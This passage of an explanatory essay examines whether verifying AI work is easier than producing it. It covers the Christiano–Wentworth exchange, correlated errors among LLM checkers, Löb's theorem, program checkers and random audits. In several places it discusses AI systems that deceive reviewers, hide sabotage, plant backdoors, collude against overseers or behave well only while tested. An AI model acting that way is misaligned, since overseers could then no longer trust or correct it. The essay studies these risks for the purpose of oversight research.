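- the result of the check closely follows the quality of the solution
- the check can rank solutions, instead of only passing or failing them

The training algorithm uses the result of each check to determine which way to adjust the model, so faster and more accurate checks allow more useful adjustments. If a check takes two seconds, a thousand computers can perform about 43 million a day. Wei contrasts this with testing a new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, which takes years even though the diet can be proposed in a moment.

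One of his examples is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and keeps improving on those that score well. It worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven hexagons of a given size. A computer can quickly confirm that the eleven fit and measure the outer hexagon, so even a slight improvement counts. AlphaEvolve can make progress without proving that any arrangement is the smallest possible.

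Wei also points out that preparation can make a task easier to verify. Checking a program by reading it is slow, but once someone has written a thorough set of tests, they can run it on any number of programs.

Calling this a law overstates the evidence. Wei observes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But he also says that benchmarks failing those conditions would be unlikely to become popular, so there are few hard-to-verify benchmarks for comparison. The mechanism is still plausible, since reinforcement learning can't use a check that is impractical to run.

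The law also differs from Christiano's and Leike's claims, which compare the work of checking an answer with the work of producing one, whereas Wei's conditions concern how fast and accurate the check is. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, but a computer can do either almost instantly, so the task suits reinforcement learning. Judging a scientific paper may take a hundredth of the time needed to write it and still be far too slow to repeat millions of times.

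### Sending work back

Christiano uses a pile of sand to illustrate the reply about hard-to-judge answers. If a customer asks for a pile more than six inches tall and gets one that exceeds six inches by a ten-millionth of an inch, confirming its height would take very precise instruments. The customer can avoid judging this borderline case by asking for a taller pile.

Leike applies the same rule to research by AI systems, saying people should "discard" it if they "can't rigorously evaluate it". In one of his examples, a model writes code that relies on a certain number being prime but can't give any evidence that it is. The reviewer throws the code out, even though the model may be right. Leike accepts that people may then have to use less efficient code or do the task themselves. The rule gives up some completeness, because it can reject correct work, to protect soundness.

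It protects soundness only if the verifier can recognize when it is unable to judge an answer. The owner of the sand pile can see that the height is close to the limit. But in an example from Leike, a malicious system can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used during training. A reviewer who has never heard of this trick would see nothing unusual in the training code and approve it. Leike also mentions a similar problem with nutritional supplements. Few buyers can test what a pill contains, but many buy it anyway, and low-quality products flood the market.

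Repeated refusal can also let more faulty work through. Suppose 30 per cent of a prover's submissions are clearly good, 2 per cent are faulty but look just as good, and the reviewer sends back the rest. If the prover resubmits until something passes, one in 16 accepted answers will be faulty. On a harder task, perhaps only 2 per cent of submissions are clearly good, while 2 per cent are still convincing fakes. Half of the accepted answers will then be faulty, even though the reviewer refuses 96 per cent of submissions. Being stricter helps only if it removes a larger share of the fakes than of the good work.

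The 2021 verifiers showed a related effect. Cobbe and colleagues found that results improved as the verifier chose among more attempts, up to about 400 per problem, and then declined. They suggested that a larger search was more likely to turn up wrong solutions that fooled the verifier, even though nobody had trained the generator to fool it.

Rejecting work is safest when acceptance doesn't depend on the reviewer's confidence. Leike describes a system that must supply a formal proof with every mathematical claim. A proof checker rejects any claim without a valid proof, so it doesn't have to recognise which claims it can't judge. For work that no such program can check, he regards knowing when to trust an AI assistant's help as a central open problem. He worries that a system might learn to recognise tasks its evaluators can't judge and behave differently on them.

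Developers can measure part of this. In the same talk, Leike proposes planting subtle flaws in real answers and testing whether reviewers find them, with and without an assistant. Developers could also use the test to measure how often reviewers confidently approve a flawed answer. But it covers only the kinds of flaw that a person or model planted.

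## The view that checking is often harder

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that people who think checking is easier than producing have generalised from a selected group of problems. P ≠ NP supports their view only for problems in NP, which are easy to check by definition. Wentworth calls this narrower version "rather a less impressive claim".

Wentworth's counterexample is about whether a program halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one line that prints "hello", but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. Wentworth leaves readers to argue about what this means for AI.

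### One program and every program

A short proof shows that no checker can always tell whether a given program halts on a given input. Suppose such a checker existed. A programmer could use it to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses the checker to test whether that program halts when run on its own text. Contrary then does the opposite of what the checker reports, running forever if the report is "halts" and halting if the report is "runs forever". When Contrary is run on its own text, it therefore runs forever if the checker reports that it halts, and halts if the checker reports that it runs forever. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist.

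The producer needs to find only one program that halts, and can choose a simple one, while the checker has to be right about every possible program. One commenter suggests that the fair comparison would be with producing every program that halts. A computer can list them by running all programs in turns, a few steps each. But someone waiting for a particular program to appear on the list can't always tell whether it ever will, as with a search for a proof.

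The theorem doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to check. The easiest programs to write are usually easy to check too. For example, a program without loops or recursion always halts. So the halting example leaves open whether someone can easily produce an individual object that others can't check.

Another commenter's example of such an object is the hash of a large prime. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input into a string from which nobody knows how to recover the input. Someone can pick a large prime at random, apply the function and ask a friend whether the resulting string is the hash of a prime. If the choice of prime used 128 random bits, the friend has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities to try. As with the product of two large primes, the producer knows the answer because they made the object, and they can make it easy to check by sending the prime.

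A cooperative producer will send such help but an adversary won't, which is why being right about every input can matter in practice. Suppose a reviewer wrongly approves one program in a million. An honest programmer is very unlikely to submit one of those programs. But a dishonest prover that can predict the reviewer's verdicts could privately search ten million programs, find about ten that she would wrongly approve, and submit only those, so she would be wrong about everything it sent her.

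### The exchange under Wentworth's post

In the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Christiano uses a pile of sand to illustrate refusing borderline work. He applies the same rule to programs. If he asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, he can tell the programmer to try again.

A commenter who defends the post answers that an adversary will look for flawed work that seems clearly fine to the reviewer, rather than submit borderline cases. The commenter also questions Christiano's everyday evidence, because people mostly outsource tasks whose results are easy to check. The commenter argues that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a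 death sentence.

Christiano replies that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that rule either. He accepts that a lot of fraud goes unnoticed, but says that delegating to AI needs only a "meaningful probability of being caught".

Whether an imperfect overseer is enough depends on how much harm a miss would do. If an overseer has a 20 per cent chance of catching each act of sabotage, independently of the others, it has an 89 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten acts. That may be enough if the overseer can then shut the system down and repair the damage. But the first act still has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, so the overseer offers little protection if a single success would be irreversible.

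Christiano replies that a software security hole is easy to confirm once someone points it out. Another commenter asks how the process of pointing out holes is supposed to end. People can fix one reported problem after another without establishing that none remain. Fixing problems separately may not work either. For example, it is trivial to design a medical test with no false positives, or one with no false negatives, but much harder to avoid both.

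Christiano says a more interesting challenge would be a program with a vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after someone points it out. The commenter defending the post replies that people would mostly fail to recognise such a case, so not having seen one is very weak evidence that they are rare. The commenter offers jury trials as indirect evidence, arguing that if juries are unreliable, ordinary people must sometimes miss a flaw in an argument even when a lawyer identifies it. Another reader objects that jurors may have misunderstood or ignored the criteria for a verdict.

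Christiano suggests looking at areas where the truth eventually becomes known. If Alice claims to have found a vulnerability and he can't follow her reasoning, she can prove it by attacking the system. People can also look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, without waiting for one that is impossible to confirm. In some results he looked at from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, he found that laypeople could recognise the attacks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

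The lack of counterexamples is stronger evidence the harder people have looked for them. Suppose that, if hard-to-confirm flaws were common, a casual observer would have a 5 per cent chance of recognising one and a deliberate search would have an 80 per cent chance of finding one. Seeing none should barely change the casual observer's mind, but a deliberate search that finds none cuts the odds that such flaws are common by a factor of five. The contest provides evidence from a deliberate search, but human programmers wrote the entries, so it provides little evidence about what a more capable AI system could hide.

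### Choosing the proof system freely

Another commenter defends the usual saying by formalizing the point that a verifier can ignore the certificate and solve the question directly. In a fixed proof system, checking proofs can be harder than producing them. But if people may choose any sound and complete proof system, they can choose one in which every proof is blank. The verifier then runs the algorithm a prover would use to find an ordinary proof and accepts if it finds one, so checking is no harder than producing an ordinary proof.

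This settles the matter when the prover has to answer a question someone else set. It doesn't refute Wentworth's example, because his producer chooses the program. A prover who had to say whether someone else's program halts would face the same impossibility as the checker.

The construction is also little help to an overseer, who would need the prover's algorithm and as much computing power as the prover used. If the prover is an AI system that people don't understand or trust, rerunning it gives them no independent reason to believe the answer.

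A more useful suggestion in the thread is to require a proof with each answer and send back any answer whose proof is too hard to check. For a program that halts, the proof can be the number of steps it takes to halt. The verifier runs the program for that many steps and sees whether it halts, which is practical if the number isn't enormous.

Some claims about an AI system's plans may have no short proof that a verifier could check. One commenter compares the claim that a plan contains no hidden message to problems in co-NP, where the verifier has to rule out every possibility. Checking whether a series of actions is the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be more like a problem in PSPACE, the class that includes deciding whether a player can force a win at Hex.

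### Defects that buyers don't notice

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of his disagreements with Christiano to one difference. He thinks Christiano believes that checking solutions is generally easy and that delegation therefore basically works. Wentworth believes people usually fail to notice what is wrong with the things they pay for.

Wentworth points to the things in his house, including a keyboard, a water bottle, a desk and a refrigerator. He expects that if he picked one at random and researched it in depth, he would usually find flaws that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these flaws in the shop, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He mentions single-hose portable air conditioners, which blow indoor air out of the house and so draw warm outdoor air in. He expects alignment research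 delegated to AI to have unnoticed flaws too, because the people delegating it don't fully understand what they want or know what to look at. He still thinks there is a significant chance that outsourcing most of this research would succeed.

This evidence is anecdotal. Wentworth's prediction about household goods is testable, but nobody in the discussion reports a systematic test. One commenter who researched pens in depth agrees with him. Another says that when he learns more about popular products, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't appreciated.

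A comment in the discussion describes a case where even the final result doesn't show whether someone did good work. A hundred workers build a product that fails if any one of them makes a mistake, and the company can't afford to test the whole product repeatedly. The product fails, and the worker who made one connector wants to know whether the connector was at fault. If each worker independently has a 99 per cent chance of doing the job correctly, the product works only 37 per cent of the time. A failure raises the chance that this worker made a mistake only from 1 per cent to 1.6 per cent. Finding the faulty part would be a large project in itself.

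The same comment gives the example of someone who wants to buy the refrigerator that is best by their own long-term values but can't write those values down. An AI system could supply a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is best, but the proof would have to start from assumptions about the buyer's values, and the buyer couldn't tell whether those assumptions were right.

Several replies point out that the buyer still gains. People can tell that a bottle is watertight or that a pepper grinder works without being able to make either one. Unseen defects would count against Christiano's claim only if building a better refrigerator were easier than finding the defects. These commenters think Wentworth is attacking the claim that checking is easy, when Christiano needs it only to be easier than producing. One adds that Christiano considers it hard to check whether a job candidate is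 any good.

Another reply is that choosing the best refrigerator isn't a computational problem. Counting how many ways of assigning true or false to a logical formula's symbols make the formula true is one. With many symbols, this may take longer than anyone can wait, but the method is easy to describe: try every assignment and count the ones that work. Nobody can describe any method, however slow, for scoring refrigerators by values that the buyer can't state. Even a much faster computer wouldn't help, because there is no scoring rule for it to apply. If the buyer could write down a quick rule, a computer would just score every model and pick the winner.

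A refrigerator with an unseen flaw still keeps food cold. But a commenter on Wentworth's side argues that delegating to a powerful AI system is unsafe if there is even one property that people need for survival and can't check. That property might be whether the system is strategically deceiving people, or whether, in new situations, it understands words like "human" as people do.

A critic replies that developers can detect some forms of strategic deception. If they catch simple forms, they learn that their training method tends to produce deceptive systems, and they can stop using it until they understand it better. This works if simple deception appears before undetectable deception, and if developers do stop.

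### Plans that nobody can check in advance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks people couldn't check a superhuman AI system's plans before acting on them. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that a plan worth getting from such a system would depend on things people don't know, since otherwise they could have made it themselves. They therefore couldn't work out all its consequences. The plan would also take effect in a world people only partly understand, so reading it wouldn't tell them whether the results would be good.

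Yudkowsky rejects checking by trial and error because he holds that failure on the first really dangerous try is fatal. He also does not expect AI to stay close to human ability. He points to AlphaZero, a program that surpassed everything people had learned about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. An amateur can confirm that one of its moves is legal but not that it is good. The amateur can wait for the end of the game to find out, but people would have to judge a dangerous plan before carrying it out.

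People can sometimes check an answer easily even when it contains knowledge they lacked. For example, someone who didn't know the prime factors of a large number can check them quickly once they are given. Yudkowsky's argument therefore goes too far if it is meant to rule out checking any plan that uses unfamiliar knowledge. It is strongest for plans that depend on long chains of events in the world, which nobody can test safely or prove harmless.

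Yudkowsky also cites a dispute between people as evidence. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes him on the years people in the effective altruism movement have spent arguing over whether to believe him or Christiano. Yudkowsky says that both men are honest, yet people still can't tell who is right, and that judging claims about alignment from "aliens who are possibly lying" would be worse. The dispute suggests that arguments about alignment are hard to judge, but it doesn't show that judging them is harder than producing them, because neither man has produced an argument strong enough to settle the matter.

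### Research with and without experimental feedback

Carlsmith takes an intermediate position. He asks whether people could safely use AI systems that are about as good at alignment research as the best human experts, which is a much lower bar than checking a superintelligence. His answer depends on how people can evaluate the work, and he distinguishes three cases:

- In "number-go-up" work, people look at whether a clear measure improved, such as how well a model predicts text.
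- In "normal science", people can use experiments or formal methods such as mathematical proof, though they also have to interpret the results.
- In "conceptual research", people can only think and argue about the work before they have to rely on it.

These categories depend on the available checks, not on how much insight the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research because people could evaluate it by checking its mathematics and testing its predictions. A forecast of the distant future does count, even though events will eventually show whether it was right.

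Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that has experimental feedback. In one study he cites, researchers trained language models on insecure code and found that the models became misaligned in other ways. Others can repeat such an experiment and test rival explanations. He is more worried about conceptual work, such as identifying new threats or building an overall case that a system is safe. People have often failed to agree in comparable fields, including philosophy and politics.

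He proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to find better ways of judging conceptual research. For example, researchers could leave recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists who don't know string theory can reproduce those results with the model's help. They could also write philosophical arguments with subtle mistakes and measure whether AI helps people find the mistakes.

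Recent work by Anthropic (2026) supports the optimistic part of this position. The company tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception. The agents' best method for reducing deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger, and it outperformed ideas from experienced researchers. But benchmarks measured how much safer the models became, so the task was close to simply raising a score, and the results are only weak evidence about conceptual research.

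The boundary between science and conceptual research is also less clear than the list suggests. In the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a commenter describes looking up how quickly the body reabsorbs certain neurotransmitters and finding very different numbers. Someone has to work out what each experiment measured before using its result. Carlsmith accepts that scientists must interpret their results, but notes that rival interpretations often lead to different predictions, which scientists can test.

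Carlsmith also has a partial answer to the problem of adversaries. People judge work partly by who made it and why. Suppose a manager's code review catches honest mistakes but would miss bugs that an employee hid on purpose. The review is still useful if she has good evidence that the employee isn't hiding any. With AI systems, that evidence might come from studying their behaviour or internal workings. A system secretly working against its developers could try to fake this evidence, and Carlsmith says people would then need much stricter checks on the work itself. He adds that scientific review has generally not had to withstand much deliberate sabotage.

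*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that automating alignment research could be dangerous even if the AI agents doing it weren't trying to sabotage it. According to the paper, this research includes many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Agents could make mistakes on these tasks that nobody notices, and developers might then release a dangerous system because they had a convincing but wrong assessment of its safety.

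### The crux

Christiano and Wentworth could agree about halting programs and refrigerators and still disagree about AI. They mainly disagree about whether people, with help from other AI systems, will notice when a piece of work is dangerous or when they can't judge it. Christiano expects a serious flaw either to make the work look doubtful or to become clear once someone points it out. People can then safely refuse the work and ask for something better. Wentworth expects that the work will seem to have at least one essential property that it lacks. If Wentworth is right, being more willing to refuse work won't help, because people will see no reason to refuse the work they most need to refuse.

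## Must the verifier be stronger, and who checks the verifier?

The obvious remedy for faults that an overseer can't see is a verifier at least as capable as the prover. But that verifier may have faults of its own, and the same reasoning seems to apply to it. The argument has four premises:

1. A verifier catches only errors that it can recognise.
2. A capable prover can produce errors that its verifier can't recognise.
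3. A reliable verifier must therefore be at least as capable as its prover.
4. A verifier that capable can make errors of its own, so it needs a verifier too, and so on without end.

Each known way out of the regress denies at least one of them.

| Premise | Ways to deny it |
|---|---|
| 1. Verifiers catch only errors they can recognise | Experiment: a failed test can reveal an error that nobody recognised in the design |
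| 2. Provers can produce errors outside that range | Certificates, formal proofs and program checkers: the verifier has a procedure that can expose any wrong answer. Debate and amplification: other AI systems help the verifier recognise more errors |
| 3. The verifier must be at least as capable | Sending work back: a weaker verifier can be reliable if it knows what it can't judge. Evidence about motives: a weaker verifier may be enough if the prover isn't trying to deceive it |
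| 4. Every verifier needs another one | A small checking program: people can inspect it themselves. Independent checkers: equals can catch each other's errors. Random audit: occasional careful checks may be enough |

The third premise also treats capability as a single quantity. A pocket calculator can catch an arithmetic error by the world's best mathematician, because checking that step takes only reliable arithmetic.

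### When the prover checks its own work

When one system both produces and checks an answer, the verifier is as capable as the prover, but the check can still fail. One reason is that the system may repeat an honest mistake. A model that wrongly classifies two drugs as safe together will probably make the same mistake when it reviews its own advice, so its approval is weak evidence that the advice is correct. A second pass may still catch mistakes the model makes only some of the time, and experiments on self-verification measure how often this happens.

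The other reason is strategic error. A system whose goals are served by accepting a wrong answer will accept it, however capable it is and however often someone asks. Testing whether it finds ordinary mistakes planted in its work won't reveal this, because it could report 99 per cent of them and still approve all its own sabotage.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss the same error 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent of the time. If their misses are perfectly correlated, they miss exactly the same errors, so together they still miss 10 per cent. In general, two checkers with miss rate *p* and correlation *ρ* jointly miss

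*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 5.5 per cent, so the second checker provides only half the benefit of an independent one.

Adding more checkers doesn't help catch errors that all of them miss. Suppose each checker misses 10 per cent of errors, half of those misses are errors that every checker misses, and the other misses are independent. Two checkers will then both miss about 5.3 per cent of errors, and a hundred checkers will still all miss 5 per cent.

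Agreement between two checkers is also weaker evidence when their errors are correlated. Suppose one answer in five is wrong, and each checker accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. One acceptance lowers the chance that an answer is wrong from 20 per cent to 2.4 per cent. A second acceptance lowers it to 0.25 per cent if the checkers' errors are independent, but leaves it at 2.4 per cent if they are perfectly correlated.

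Language models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. In a second comparison, with 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even after the researchers allowed for shared origins.

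Random choice is a low baseline for how often models make the same error, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. A mistake in the answer key could also make accurate models seem to err together. But a checker that picks the same wrong option as the prover won't catch the error, whatever the reason for the match.

Kim and colleagues also used some models as judges, which marked another model's answer right if it matched their own. The judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted errors they shared. They underrated more accurate models because they marked right answers wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. This supports the regress argument in the case of verifiers that have only their own answer to go on.

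Polling many models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Fifteen independent voters who were each right 75 per cent of the time would have a correct majority about 98 per cent of the time.

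At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, which the paper takes to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7 per cent of the time. Someone would also have to work out which model was right, which is the original verification problem.

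Shared errors can spread when one model consults another. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a model picks up an adviser's errors at a rate equal to the adviser's error rate multiplied by the average chance that the model adopts the wrong answer. Suppose two advisers each err on 10 per cent of questions, and the model adopts a random wrong answer 10 per cent of the time but the wrong answer it is itself most likely to give 60 per cent of the time. An adviser that makes random errors then misleads the model on 1 per cent of questions, while one that makes the model's own most likely errors misleads it on 6 per cent.

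### The limits that Gödel and Löb proved

Mathematics has a precise version of the question of whether a system can verify itself. A formal system, such as Peano arithmetic (a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers), is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. In his second incompleteness theorem (1931), Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if the system contains enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs and a program can list its axioms.

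Martin Löb's theorem (1955) extends this. Write □*S* for "the system proves *S*". If the system proves

□*S* → *S*,

meaning "if I prove *S*, then *S* is true", then it also proves *S*. So the system can vouch for its own proofs of *S* only if it can already prove *S*.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system T proves □*S* → *S*, and add "*S* is false" to its axioms. The enlarged system can prove that T doesn't prove *S*, since otherwise *S* would be true. But if T doesn't prove *S*, adding "*S* is false" to T can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since T contradicts "*S* is false", T proves *S*.

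To prove itself sound, a system would have to prove □*S* → *S* for every *S*, including "0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove that 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can prove its own soundness.

Such a proof would be poor evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is sound. A stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is consistent, as ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, does for Peano arithmetic. But ZFC can't prove its own consistency, so someone who doubts arithmetic has to trust a stronger system instead.

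These limits apply to claims about everything a system proves. They don't stop anyone, including the system, from checking a particular proof line by line.

Löb's theorem also bears on whether separate AI systems would check each other honestly. FairBot is a program that cooperates with another program if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. When two FairBots meet, let *S* be the statement that both cooperate. If *S* were provable, each program would find a proof and cooperate, so □*S* → *S* holds. The programs' formal system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it also proves *S*, and both programs find that proof and cooperate.

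Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, extended this kind of result to programs that have limited memory and time and needn't be identical. *Math for AI safety* (2026) warns that agents able to inspect each other could use such cooperation to collude against the people they work for, in ways those people couldn't detect. A prover and a verifier may therefore not be independent even if they come from different developers.

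### Trusting a successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff met Löb's theorem as an obstacle in their work on AI systems that modify themselves. They considered agents that act only after proving that the action meets some criterion, such as safety. Suppose one of these agents wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all of the successor's actions in advance. As MIRI's *New report* (2015) on this problem explains, an agent that could predict those actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor. The agent has to reason in general terms:

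- The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
- Whatever the successor proves is true.
- The successor's actions will therefore be safe.

If the successor uses the same formal system as the agent, the second line is the claim that this system is sound, which the agent can't prove. If the successor uses a stronger system that includes the agent's, the second line implies the same claim, so the agent can't prove it either. The agent may be able to approve a successor with a weaker system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle.

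The obstacle arises when an agent must approve all of its successor's judgments at once. Accepting another agent's judgment about one particular action is easier to justify, as *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out. The paper also mentions two ways to construct an endless series of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a fixed level of reasoning power. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes environments in which certain proof-based agents can approve successors similar to themselves.

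These results assume agents that rely on proof, but modern AI systems learn statistically. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical estimates, because they depend on assumed probabilities, such as the probability that its observations are correct.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses probability in place of proof. Its algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises its probabilities each day as it sees more theorems. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and sets the prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy and limited risk can make unlimited profits.

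The algorithm learns to trust its own axioms, if they are consistent, for proofs of limited length. For any function *f* that a computer can calculate, however fast it grows, the algorithm becomes almost certain as the number of days *n* increases that no proof of *f*(*n*) symbols or fewer leads from its axioms to a contradiction. It can learn to trust a stronger system in the same way, so it could start with Peano arithmetic and come to trust ZFC. A program that assumed every system was consistent until someone found a contradiction could trust these systems too, but this algorithm also learns to distrust inconsistent systems before it could find the contradictions.

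None of this conflicts with Gödel's theorem. The algorithm never becomes certain that its axioms are consistent for proofs of every length.

The algorithm also learns to trust its own later beliefs. Roughly, if it supposes that it will later consider a statement more than 95 per cent likely, then under that supposition it already considers the statement at least 95 per cent likely. Statements about its own future probabilities could create a paradox. The self-trust theorem avoids this by giving the algorithm only what *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls "limited-precision access" to its later beliefs.

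Löb's theorem therefore doesn't prevent every kind of reasoner from trusting its future self. But the future self in this result is the same algorithm after more computation, whereas a new AI system might have a different design or different aims. The algorithm also doesn't make decisions, and Garrabrant and colleagues call it impractical because it uses resources inefficiently and many of its guarantees hold only in the long run.

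In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) studied agents that make decisions by maximising expected utility. They sketched proofs that such an agent wouldn't prefer to modify itself, but the proofs need strong assumptions. In one case, they write, the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good".

### Asking the same program different questions

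A verifier often needs to trust only one answer, which is much less than trusting everything a system will ever produce. Blum and Kannan (1995), in *Designing Programs that Check Their Work*, developed checkers for single outputs of programs that nobody trusts. A checker may run the same program on other inputs and use the results. It must meet two conditions with high probability:

- If the program is right on every input, the checker accepts the output.
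- If the output is wrong, the checker rejects it, whatever the program does on other inputs.

If the output is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may give either verdict. A grant description on Grantome places this approach between proving a whole program correct, which is hard, and ordinary testing, which gives no mathematical guarantee.

One example concerns networks. Two networks are equivalent if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If the program says that networks G and H are equivalent, the checker uses further questions to work out the relabelling and then confirms it directly. If the program says that they are not equivalent, nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would work in every case. The checker can still test the claim:

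1. It tosses a coin to choose G or H.
2. It relabels the points of the chosen network at random.
3. It asks the program whether the result is equivalent to G.
4. It rejects the claim unless the program says "yes" when the coin chose G and "no" when the coin chose H.

A correct program passes every time if the networks G and H are different. If they are equivalent, a random relabelling of G looks like a random relabelling of H, so the program can only guess how the coin landed, and each round halves the chance that its false claim passes.

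Repeating the original question could produce the same wrong answer. The checker is more reliable because it uses questions whose answers should be known in advance if the claim is true, and it doesn't reveal those answers to the program.

Program checkers generally assume that a program's answer to one question doesn't depend on earlier questions, but an AI system might remember earlier questions and adjust its answers. The test for different networks still works in that case because the coin toss stays secret. Interactive proofs extend this idea to many other problems.

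### Freivalds' test

Some checks don't need any further answers from the prover. Freivalds' test, named after the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds, checks the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers, without recalculating it. Suppose a program receives

A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

and claims that their product is

C = [[19, 22], [43, 51]].

The last number should be 50. The verifier chooses a vector *r* of zeros and ones at random and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*, which are equal if C is the true product. With *r* = (1, 1), the verifier adds across each row of B to get (11, 15). Multiplying A by this gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93. But C*r* is (41, 94), so the product is false. There are four possible vectors:

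| *r* | B*r* | A(B*r*) | C*r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Error missed |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Error missed |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

If C is not the true product AB, at least half of the 0/1 vectors *r* make A(B*r*) differ from C*r*, whatever the size of the matrices. This is because AB − C has a nonzero entry. Switching the matching entry of *r* from 0 to 1 changes one entry of A(B*r*) − C*r* by that amount, so the two sides must differ for at least one of the two vectors. The chance that a false product passes *k* independent random trials is therefore at most 2⁻ᵏ.

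Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices by the textbook method takes a billion multiplications. One trial of the check takes at most three million, so 20 trials take at most 60 million and have less than a one-in-a-million chance of missing a false product.

The second premise of the regress argument fails here, because the verifier can test any false product the prover produces. The verifier uses less computation than the prover and makes up for it with a better procedure. The same computer can do both jobs if it runs the test correctly.

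However, the prover must commit to its answer before the verifier chooses the vectors. If the prover could predict that the verifier would use only (1, 0), it could put any numbers in the second column and still pass. The guarantee also depends on the algebra of matrices, and nobody has found a comparable test for whether a plan is harmless.

### Where the regress can stop

The regress can stop at a program small enough for people to inspect. The core that checks proofs in Lean is one example, and it doesn't have to become more capable when the prover does. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a similar check for systems that change their own code, in which every change must come with a proof.

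The core may still contain a bug, so a second checker written by someone else is useful. Neither checker can prove that its own logic is sound. People trust the logic partly because mathematicians have long used it without finding a contradiction. Garrabrant's algorithm learns to trust its axioms in a similar way.

An experiment can end the regress of verifiers checking verifiers with an observation. Engineers who can't find the flaw in a bridge design may still see a test bridge collapse. They must trust their eyes and instruments, but these are much easier to check than the design. Yudkowsky's objection to trial and error still applies where a failure would be irreversible. An AI system that recognises a test may also behave well only until the test ends.

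Independent checkers can stop the regress without a stronger verifier, but developers need to measure how independent they are, which they can do with Leike's planted-flaw test. If two checkers each miss ten of 100 planted errors, and six of these are missed by both, the pair misses 6 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent if the checkers were independent. Using different training data, methods and sources of evidence may reduce the overlap. The test wouldn't show whether the checkers would collude.

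A random audit applies a slow, reliable check to a small sample of the work, and the prover can't predict which pieces the auditors will choose. If 1 per cent of a system's outputs are faulty, an audit of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. That is enough to detect frequent faults, but if a single output in 10,000 is disastrous, the same audit has only a 3 per cent chance of including it. The auditors must also be able to recognise the fault, so random audits let a reliable check cover more work but still depend on having one.

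## Debate: letting two provers argue before a weaker judge

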